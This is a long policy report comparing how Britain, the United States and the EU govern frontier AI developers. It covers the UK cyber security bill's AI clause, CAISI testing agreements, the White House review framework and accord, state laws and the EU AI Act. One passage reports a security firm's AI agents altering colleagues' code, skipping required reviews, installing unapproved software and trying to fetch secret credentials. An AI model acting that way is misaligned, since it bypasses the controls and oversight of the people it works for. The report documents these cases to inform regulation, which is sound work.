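Burnham's ministers have sent mixed signals about reviving it. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious risks to national security. Such a power would go well beyond anything Britain has, since it would apply to a model rather than to a particular use of it. Later that month, at Labour's annual conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Two weeks later he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The two statements are consistent if he thinks a frontier AI law isn't necessary yet, but he has not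 said what would make one necessary.

### The copyright argument

Narayan's main argument against needing a bill was that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, which some researchers fear nobody could control. Narayan said that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law makes it "currently illegal" to develop a frontier language model of the usual kind on British soil.

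Training a language model involves copying enormous amounts of text, most of it under copyright. British law has an exception for copying works for computer analysis, but only for non-commercial research. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that training is lawful only if the developer uses its own material or has a licence for other people's. Buyers took Narayan to be describing how hard and expensive it would be in practice to license data on that scale.

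Buyers nevertheless thought that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but it is unlikely to be a crime. Copyright owners enforce their rights by suing, so the developer risks paying damages. A rich enough developer could accept that risk, or avoid it by buying licences.

The leading British case shows another limit. Getty Images, the photograph agency, sued the developer Stability AI for copying its pictures to train an image generator. Gregor Schmid, a partner at Taylor Wessing, pointed out to Breese that Getty had dropped the training claim by the time of the trial because it accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court also rejected Getty's argument that the finished model was itself an infringing copy, but gave Getty permission to appeal on that point. Under that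 judgment, a company could train a model abroad and offer it to British customers without infringing copyright by doing so.

This defeats Narayan's argument as a reason not to legislate. Almost every frontier model that British people use comes from abroad, and a model that gets into a British hospital's network is just as dangerous if its developer trained it in Texas. Copyright law also doesn't separate dangerous models from harmless ones. A developer could lawfully train a very dangerous system on licensed text, but would break the law by training a harmless one on pirated novels. His point about infrastructure is better, since frontier training does need huge data centres, but it describes British industry as it is now, which the government is trying to change.

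### The AI clause in the cyber security bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the closest thing to a frontier AI law before Parliament, although its drafters did not intend it as one. It updates 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services, such as energy, transport, health and drinking water, to protect their computer systems. It also extends the regulations to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. The government introduced the bill in the Commons in November 2025. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists a version amended in committee in February 2026, a version reintroduced in May after a new session began, and a Lords version in June.

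Ministers at first kept AI out of the bill. In February Ben Spencer, a Conservative shadow minister, proposed an amendment so that the incident-reporting rules would take account of new kinds of failure in machine-learning systems, including failures where somebody had prevented the harm. The government replied that the bill was neutral between technologies and that regulators should mainly handle AI risks at the point of use, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026). The government said "We regulate only where we must" in a debate on 14 July, recorded by Westminster Brief, in which it was still defending the narrow scope of the rules.

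The attack on Hugging Face took place the same week, and other incidents followed. On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced that the government would explore strengthening the bill against AI risks, including loss of control. It would also look at how organisations could identify and report near misses, which was close to what Spencer had proposed eight months earlier. The government tabled its AI clause on 19 October.

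The clause is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation, meaning regulations that ministers make under an Act, will follow after consultation with industry. Miller writes in *Cyber security* that the government may gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. He has an interest in finding the clause weak, because he runs a company that sells security for AI agents and wants a tougher law, but he quotes the clause's wording.

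Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, gives a very different account. She wrote that the clause would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world. The government would, she said, have broad discretion to inspect companies, test their platforms and make them test their models, and companies that did not comply would face sanctions. She also complained that the government had introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament perhaps one day to examine it.

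Smith's argument depends on how a developer comes within the bill. It has no category for frontier developers. But regulators can designate a "critical supplier" to an essential service, and she argues that if an energy company uses an AI model, the model's developer could become one. As introduced, the bill set four main conditions for designation:

1. The company supplies goods or services directly to an operator of an essential service, or to a digital or IT provider that the bill covers.
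2. The company relies on network and information systems to make that supply.
3. An incident affecting those systems could disrupt the service that the customer provides.
4. The disruption would be likely to have a significant effect on the economy or on the day-to-day functioning of society in the UK.

Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the bill covers firms that provide relevant services in the UK, wherever they are established. Smith is therefore right that the regime can reach a developer in San Francisco, but the conditions are strict. The government's examples of critical suppliers, which Travers Smith repeats, are companies that provide diagnostics to the NHS or chemicals to water companies. A regulator would have to find that an essential service depended on the developer to a similar degree. Supplying a chatbot that a power station's office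 staff use to draft emails would not be enough.

The first condition is a particular problem for Smith's claim about open-weight models. A developer that publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download has no supply contract with a power company that downloads them, and the company can run the model on its own machines even if the developer's systems fail, so it would be hard to call the developer a direct supplier. Many customers also buy access to models through a cloud company, which is then the more natural candidate for direct supplier.

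The two accounts also describe different stages of the same process. In the week the clause appeared, Smith described the furthest that ministers might take it. Miller wrote after the Commons debate in late November, about the event that has to happen before they can act. If the clause mainly enables later regulations, as Telecompaper's summary suggests, then Miller better describes what the government could do soon after the bill becomes law, which is to ask questions after an AI agent has caused an incident. Smith's inspections and compulsory tests would depend on designation, further regulations, or both. Neither account describes a general power to inspect any developer in the world, or to examine a model before release merely because it is powerful.

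Even the information power has an unclear scope. Miller objects that nobody can lose oversight they never had. A company that sets an agent to work and never checks on it might claim to be outside the clause. A court would probably resist that reading, since it would reward the most careless firms, but clearer drafting would have avoided the argument. In the Commons debate, Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover. According to Miller, the minister replied that he might have to write to her. The clause might still prove useful, but if the minister had a definite use in mind, he would have had an example ready.

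Near misses are a more serious gap. Miller's company monitored its own AI agents and found them changing colleagues' code, skipping required reviews and installing unapproved outside software. One tried to fetch secret credentials from the company's live systems, but the company's defences stopped it. Nothing was damaged, so there was no incident to report, and under the bill disclosing such an event would be voluntary. These accounts come from a single firm describing its own systems, and it has a product to sell. Still, they fit the Cabinet Office's view in October that near misses were worth collecting.

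Computer Weekly reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel, supported by the campaign group ControlAI, wanted the bill to go further and include a "kill switch", a last-resort power to shut down data centres and computer systems if an AI system threatened a catastrophe. The government did not endorse it. The power might help against a dangerous system running on British machines, but ministers could not use it to shut down data centres in other countries, and by Narayan's account Britain lacks the data centres to build the most capable systems.

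The government did seek other strong powers. Mondaq counts 64 government amendments to the bill and quotes Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, as saying they would set up a regime for high-risk vendors and let ministers create a scheme that could force companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing. Either might affect an AI developer through its customers. Ministers could perhaps keep a model they distrust out of a British power station, but the developer could still train it and sell it elsewhere.

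The bill was not yet law on 30 November, when IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* described it as something the government planned to pass. Burnham was facing MPs three days after the Department for Work and Pensions announced disruption that turned out to be a cyber-attack, apparently carried out with AI tools. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The bill's basic security requirements, which include faster incident reports and tougher penalties, would do more to address this kind of attack than its AI clause would. The National Cyber Security Centre said recent AI-assisted attacks had exploited weaknesses that were not new, but that AI had made them faster and cheaper to find and use.

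### What two parliamentary committees recommended

Two committees told ministers in the autumn that this was not enough. In a September report on AI regulation, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a dedicated AI bill, a statutory oversight body, and a statutory basis for AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's summary of the reply, the government committed to none of the three but promised to keep the existing framework under review.

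If Parliament established AISI by Act, ministers could no longer close it or change its purpose without going back to Parliament, but its testers would still need a developer's permission to access a model. To remove that need, the Act would have to give AISI a right of access and penalise developers that refuse.

*Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report of 18 November, dealt with powers of this kind more directly. Its list of ten gaps included the two powers that Burnham's guardrails leave out, access to models and a power to stop, and it also proposed a regulator. These recommendations depend on one another. Officials would need access to know when to use the power to stop, and they would need that power to act on any danger they found. Someone also has to make the decision and defend it in court, which AISI was never set up to do.

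Developers share sensitive details with AISI partly because it cannot punish them, and they would be more guarded if it enforced the rules. A separate regulator that could call on AISI for technical advice would reduce this problem, though companies would soon notice, and share less, if what they told AISI kept reaching the regulator.

The government normally replies to a select committee within two months, so its response to *Guardrails for growth* was not due until January 2027. Its record that autumn gave little sign of enthusiasm for the report. In the Lords, Lord Birt complained that the cyber bill covered only 12 sectors and left out too much of the economy. He proposed an Office for Cyber Resilience with a wide remit and the power to recommend bringing new sectors under the rules. Mondaq reports that the government was resisting the idea of a single regulator. Birt's office would have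 dealt with cyber security rather than frontier models as such, but ministers had now turned down new central bodies in both fields.

### Whether to legislate now

The best argument for waiting is that Britain needs the models more than their developers need Britain. Smith points out that Britain has no developer that makes general-purpose models. She gives the example of a flaw in PHP that someone using OpenAI's tools discovered in the week of her article. Experts think about 70 per cent of websites use PHP, a programming language. The Straits Times reports that governments and companies around the world took websites offline on 22 October while they protected themselves. A country that received the best models late would have fared worse. Smith also cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in the UK compared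 with the US.

That concern is real, but it applies most to rules that make a release slow or uncertain. Britain had no frontier AI law when those delays occurred, so such a law cannot have caused them. Replacing the present voluntary tests with a duty to give AISI access for a fixed period would add little delay for companies that already cooperate. It would add more for the others, and some of them might withhold a model from Britain rather than comply. Ministers would then have to decide how much it mattered to have a model available in Britain if its developer would not let anyone test it.

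Flexibility is the other reason for waiting. The abilities of frontier models change faster than Parliament legislates. The cyber bill has taken more than a year, and its AI clause responds to incidents that happened after the bill had passed through the Commons. A detailed statute drafted in 2024 might have concentrated on chatbots and missed agents. Parliament could avoid this by putting the main duties in an Act and leaving the thresholds and tests to regulations, but ministers would then make much of the decision. Kidron, Holmes and Smith each objected to some form of this, in response to three different sets of proposals. Ministers have therefore already accepted some loss of scrutiny in exchange for flexibility, without gaining the powers over frontier models that might justify it.

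Supporters of legislating now argue that voluntary access fails when it matters most, because a developer that is about to lose a race or has just found something alarming in its own model has more reason than usual to keep outsiders away. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, told ITPro that the laboratories have given outside evaluators some access but are unlikely to open up fully by choice. He suggested making transparency a condition of operating in Britain. That would use the government's only leverage over a foreign company, its access to British customers, but could backfire if the company decides that those customers are not worth the trouble.

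On balance, a narrow law looks better justified than no law. The government already says that developers should submit to independent checks, report incidents quickly and hold back systems they can't control, and AISI already has staff who can do the checks. A short Act could make the first two legal duties without settling every question about how to regulate AI. A power to stop a release is harder to design, because it needs a standard of danger that a court could apply. It would also be the most likely of the three to provoke a dispute with the US government.

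## What do Washington and the American states require?

As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires an American developer to test a frontier model, publish its risks or get permission before releasing it. Federal officials examine many of these models before release, but only because the developers have agreed to it. The legal duties come from the states, and California's have applied since January. President Trump's administration has spent a year trying to override state AI laws, but Congress has not passed a statute to do so.

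### Testing agreements with CAISI

CAISI, the Department of Commerce's testing body, depends on developers' consent, as AISI does. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before public release and study them afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024 and renegotiated them to match the administration's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Meta was not among the five companies.

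The agreements have given CAISI good access. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. On paper, this matches the best access AISI gets in London.

CAISI itself is fragile. Congress has never established it by statute, so a Commerce Secretary could redirect or close it without anyone else's approval. In April the administration pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because White House officials disliked his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned a few months later. The head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, has been CAISI's acting director since then.

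CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (8 November 2026). In August, members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both may happen, but by not publishing its findings, CAISI has given up a way to put pressure on developers.

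### A review framework that the public cannot read

A second voluntary scheme runs alongside these agreements and gives the intelligence agencies a larger role. It began with Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company held it back from the public. Officials drafted an executive order on reviewing such models, and some publicly compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. In late May Trump cancelled the signing at the last moment after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against it (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

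Trump signed a very similar order on 2 June. The review period was a compromise: the first draft had allowed officials up to 90 days with a model and the companies had wanted 14, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026). The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a process with four steps:

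1. Officials build a classified set of tests for a model's cyber capabilities and choose the score above which it counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that definition. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence from electronic communications, decides.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to other trusted partners.
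4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen critical infrastructure against attack.

The order also states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. So the NSA can classify a model as dangerous, but the order gives nobody the power to stop its release. The order's tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold.

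The companies agreed to the detailed framework at the White House in August, and the administration decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, pieced together some of the contents from reports and an unnamed source. The framework apparently applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though it does not clearly define either condition. Companies submit models that are nearly ready for release, and a group of officials from across the administration reviews them. During the review, a company may have to limit its employees' access to the model. That would be unusual, since most proposals for regulating AI focus on public release and neglect developers' internal use of models.

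Open-weight models seem to be outside the framework. This makes some sense because their developers have less money and a 30-day review would delay them. But the exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. Smaller developers aren't sure they benefit from it, because customers may come to prefer closed models that the government has reviewed.

The secrecy has drawn criticism from people who disagree about regulation. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime". In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition that wants stricter rules asked the administration to publish the framework while Congress was working on its own framework.

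Thierer's description is legally wrong, because a developer may decline a review and still release the model, but it could be right in practice. The administration has other ways to hurt an uncooperative company. In June it applied export controls to two Anthropic models, and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, points out that this forced the company to withdraw them from the public. A developer that remembers this may not feel free to refuse a review. Nobody outside the process can tell how much pressure developers face, which is a good reason to publish the framework.

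### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord fits on one page, most of which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes. It opens with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Each signatory then promises four layers of checks:

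- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team.** These employees check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
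- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent of the company assesses the same controls.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the work, receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

The promise about hacking is a direct response to the summer's incidents with AI agents. The outside auditor is close to Burnham's guardrail of independent verification, so the British and American governments asked for similar things within two months of each other.

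The third layer is weaker than it looks because the auditor checks whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A poor safeguard can therefore pass the audit if it works as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves. The audit results go to the board, and do not go to the government or the public under any of the four layers.

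The accord has no legal force. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". Six weeks after the signing, the administration had not said how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises. The text says that turning the four layers into law "may make sense" as the technology develops, which suggests that the signatories do not object in principle.

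A company could still get into legal trouble over the accord in two ways. First, federal law prohibits companies from deceiving consumers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, has for many years pursued firms that broke their own privacy policies. It could make the same argument against a developer that advertised independent audits but never had any done. It would have to show that the false claim was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them.

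Keeping the promises also carries a legal risk, because competitors that meet to agree on standards may break antitrust law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Congress could pass a statute to protect genuine safety cooperation, but a promise signed at the White House gives the companies no such protection.

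### The Super Intelligence Force and the FTC

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, a few days after the meeting with the companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its leader is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Clayton has suggested that AI could follow finance, where regulators and firms developed ways of managing risk together. That is an odd model for an administration that rejects regulation, because financial regulators could punish firms that managed their risks badly.

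The Force can recommend policy but has no power over developers. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, nothing gave it a role in enforcing the accord as of early October. Its report is due within 120 days, in early 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter covers whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. It also covers the consequences of excessive regulation. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who has co-written the main AI bill in the House, objected that the Force had no authorisation from Congress and no lasting strategy.

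The FTC is the nearest federal equivalent to a regulator of frontier developers, because it can demand documents and testimony and ask a court to enforce the demand if a company refuses. On 30 September one of its officials confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. Like Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, the FTC protects consumers and competition. It can punish a company for lying about a model's safety, and in some cases for exposing consumers to harm they couldn't reasonably avoid, but it has no authority to approve a model before release.

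Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice-chair of the Force, so he is investigating the companies while helping to lead a group whose stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI. The two roles are compatible if careless companies threaten that lead, but a developer may reasonably wonder which role will matter more to Ferguson.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

American states have broad powers to protect the people who live in them, and they do not need Washington's permission to pass a safety law. Three of them have used those powers on frontier developers. This was the position in early December 2026:

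| Law | When it applies | Who must comply | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Since 1 January 2026 | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations; most duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model |
| RAISE Act (New York) | From 1 January 2027 | Developers above the same compute and revenue thresholds | Publish a safety framework and follow it; register with the state |
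| SB 315 (Illinois) | Annual audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Submit to an independent safety audit every year |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | Signed in September 2026 | Organisations that audit AI | Go through a state process for validating auditors |

The 10^26 operations are the additions and multiplications that computers perform to train a model, including later fine-tuning. Only a few companies can afford that many. The revenue test separates large companies from a university or young company that manages one very large training run. These thresholds give developers the certainty that the British definition of frontier AI lacks. But the amount of computation is a crude measure of danger. A developer may find a way to build an equally dangerous model with less computation, and the law would not cover that model.

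SB 53 is the most developed of the three laws. It defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyber-attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks, when it uses outside evaluators and how it protects model parameters from theft. It must review the framework every year and explain any significant change.

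The developer must publish a report by the day it releases each new frontier model. The report summarises the company's assessment of catastrophic risk and the part that outside evaluators played. The developer must also send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Such risks can arise before release, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. Employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger have legal protection from retaliation.

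SB 53 requires a developer to follow its published framework and bars it from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks either rule. The law does not require outside evaluation, but a developer must disclose how far it used it. Nor does the law specify which tests to run or how safe a model has to be, and it gives no official the power to hold back a release. A developer could therefore limit its obligations by promising very little in its framework. Publication discourages this to some extent, because journalists, customers and rival companies can compare frameworks.

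In 2025, New York's legislature approved a much stricter bill than the one that became law. It would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have let a court decide that a model was too dangerous to release. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Developers argued that nobody could know in advance what a court would find unreasonable. That is a fair complaint about a young technology, though courts also decide whether the risks of cars and medicines are unreasonable.

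The Illinois audits address the main weakness of the other two laws, under which developers assess themselves. From 2028, an outside auditor must examine a developer's safety work every year. This requirement resembles the third layer of the White House Accord, but it is legally binding, whereas developers can stop following the accord at any time. Annual audits are still a slow check on companies that release new models every few months, since a developer could train, release and replace a model between audits.

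Audits also need competent auditors, and hardly anyone has audited a frontier developer. The firms that do this work will depend on a few rich clients for their income, as the credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. California's two laws of September 2026 address this by creating a process to validate AI auditors. Earlier versions of SB 813 would have given developers certified by an approved body a defence if someone sued over harm from a model. Validation makes audits more trustworthy but doesn't oblige developers to commission them.

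### The attempts to override state law

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law takes precedence over state law, which is known as pre-emption. This normally requires an Act of Congress, or a regulation that an agency makes with authority from Congress. A president can't cancel California's AI law alone, so the administration has had to oppose it indirectly.

Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted by 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill, and that winter Republican leaders failed to get a similar measure into the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which instructed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC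 Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and that on 1 July the FTC began consulting on a statement that federal law implicitly overrides conflicting state laws, with Colorado's AI Act as its example. It also reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law.

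The administration's pressure may have worked better than its legal arguments. In 2024, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a weaker one that mainly requires companies to notify people. Colorado's politicians had had doubts about the original law for some time, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

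The Utah case is clearer and concerns frontier AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill that used the same threshold of 10^26 operations as California and would have made large developers publish safety plans. It passed a House committee without opposition. On 12 February the White House wrote to the state Senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and thought it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the state Senate. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting senator in the Republican primary by more than two to one.

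None of this has removed the duties in California, New York or Illinois. In Congress, the debate has shifted from whether to override such laws to what should replace them. In June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, circulated a draft that would have frozen state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. On 23 July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. In exchange, states could not impose their own new obligations on developers for risk transparency, auditing or incident reporting.

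The November midterm elections then gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version with "floor preemption", which would keep a state law in force if it protected people better than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the change, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

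A Democratic majority does not guarantee a law. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. With 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, the Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to join them. That seems unlikely now, though a serious incident could make it more likely. Trump could also change his mind, as he did when he signed the June order less than two weeks after cancelling it.

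### One national rule, or none

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, argued for a single standard at a conference on 1 December. He said that states may define AI products differently and that their rules can conflict, as when some online safety laws make a service check its users' ages but limit the personal data it can use to do so. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Schruers expected small businesses to suffer most and some services to withdraw from difficult states.

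The chief economist of CCIA, a tech trade group, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that rests on the group's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The same study counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025.

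These arguments have some force for AI law in general, but much less for frontier safety. Very few of those 131 laws deal with catastrophic risk. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are designed to spare small businesses, and they are similar enough that a developer could publish one framework in both states. OpenAI seems to find the state rules tolerable. In June it proposed a federal law that would codify recent and pending state laws, an approach it called "reverse federalism" (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

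A better argument for national rules is that no state can deal with a catastrophe alone. An Illinois law does little about a model that a developer elsewhere doesn't offer in Illinois, and state officials lack the NSA's knowledge of cyber-attacks. Even Fiefia, who opposes broad pre-emption, thinks Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

He objects that, in the meantime, only the states have laws, so a measure that overrides them without creating equivalent federal duties would leave developers with none. The White House's March proposal came close to this. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a machine-generated summary that no editor had yet checked, lists both the pre-emption of state laws and a promise of no new regulatory bodies. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning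 that companies would use it in court to get state laws struck down. Fiefia said that three years "is a lifetime in AI".

The FRONTIER Act is different, because even its first version would have replaced the state duties with federal ones. But Congress updates its laws slowly, and the original bill would have stopped the states from responding to new dangers in the areas it covered. Trahan's floor solves that problem but makes the rules less uniform. Someone would have to decide whether, for example, a state law with stricter audits but narrower incident reports was "more protective" than the federal one, and companies would probably take the question to court. That loss of uniformity looks bearable for frontier safety laws, because they apply to a small number of very rich companies. Schruers would have a stronger case against state variation in rules that apply to every business that uses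 AI.

### A developer in California and a developer in London

The rhetoric of the American and British governments is a poor guide to what developers in each country have to do. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report on each new frontier model, though Trump's officials are trying to remove laws like this. The British government speaks of a "solemn duty", but British law doesn't require developers to do any of these things.

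California's advantage is smaller than it seems. Its law mostly makes developers keep promises they wrote themselves, and a future Act of Congress could override it. The law also covers companies without offices in the state, so a British company that trained a large enough model and offered it to Californians would probably have to comply. Google DeepMind, London's best-known AI laboratory, belongs to a Californian company that already has to comply. British officials can read the framework Google publishes, but no British law lets them demand one.

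## What does the EU AI Act require of frontier developers?

The EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand safety documents from any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. British officials see such documents from Google only if the company chooses to share them. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties, which take up less than a page of the Act. A 40-page chapter of the Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. Companies don't have to sign the Code, so it matters whether a duty comes from the Act or only from the Code.

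### How a model enters the top category

The Act's term for a frontier model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* lists two ways a model can fall into this category. The first is to have "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The second is for the Commission to decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

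The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities is close to the British government's 2023 definition of frontier AI, and on its own it would leave developers just as unsure whether the law covers them. The Act therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. This threshold is a tenth of the one in California and New York, so the EU's rules cover smaller models.

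The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out what happens next:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will meet it.
2. The developer may argue in the same notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. The Commission can reject the argument, and the heavier duties then apply.
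4. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk, without revealing trade secrets.

If a developer does not notify the Commission about a model, the Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk when it learns of that risk. The developer can ask the Commission to reconsider the designation after six months, but only with new reasons.

The early notice means the Commission can learn about a frontier model while the developer is still training it. The law firm Pinsent Masons, citing the Act's recitals, explains that training a large model takes a lot of planning, so a developer should know before training ends that the model will pass the threshold. No British law requires developers to give ministers the same notice.

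The threshold, like California's, is a crude measure of danger. Pinsent Masons raised this problem after DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it had trained a strong model with far less computing power than its American rivals. A developer can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer when it answers, without adding to the training total.

The Act lets the Commission designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold, which Californian officials cannot do under SB 53. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology improves, and a developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model is harmless. These provisions fix most of the errors that relying on a single number would cause, although the Commission has to notice a small but dangerous model before it can designate it.

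### What Articles 53 to 55 require

Article 53 of the EU AI Act gives every developer of a general-purpose model four basic duties. The developer must keep technical documentation, including test results, and provide it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Article 54 adds that most developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

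Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk. The American review framework, by contrast, seems to exclude open-weight models however capable they are.

The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- **Evaluation.** The developer tests the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave or get past its safeguards.
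- **Risk assessment and mitigation.** It assesses and reduces systemic risks that could arise from developing the model, selling it or using it.
- **Incidents.** It keeps track of serious incidents and reports them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures.
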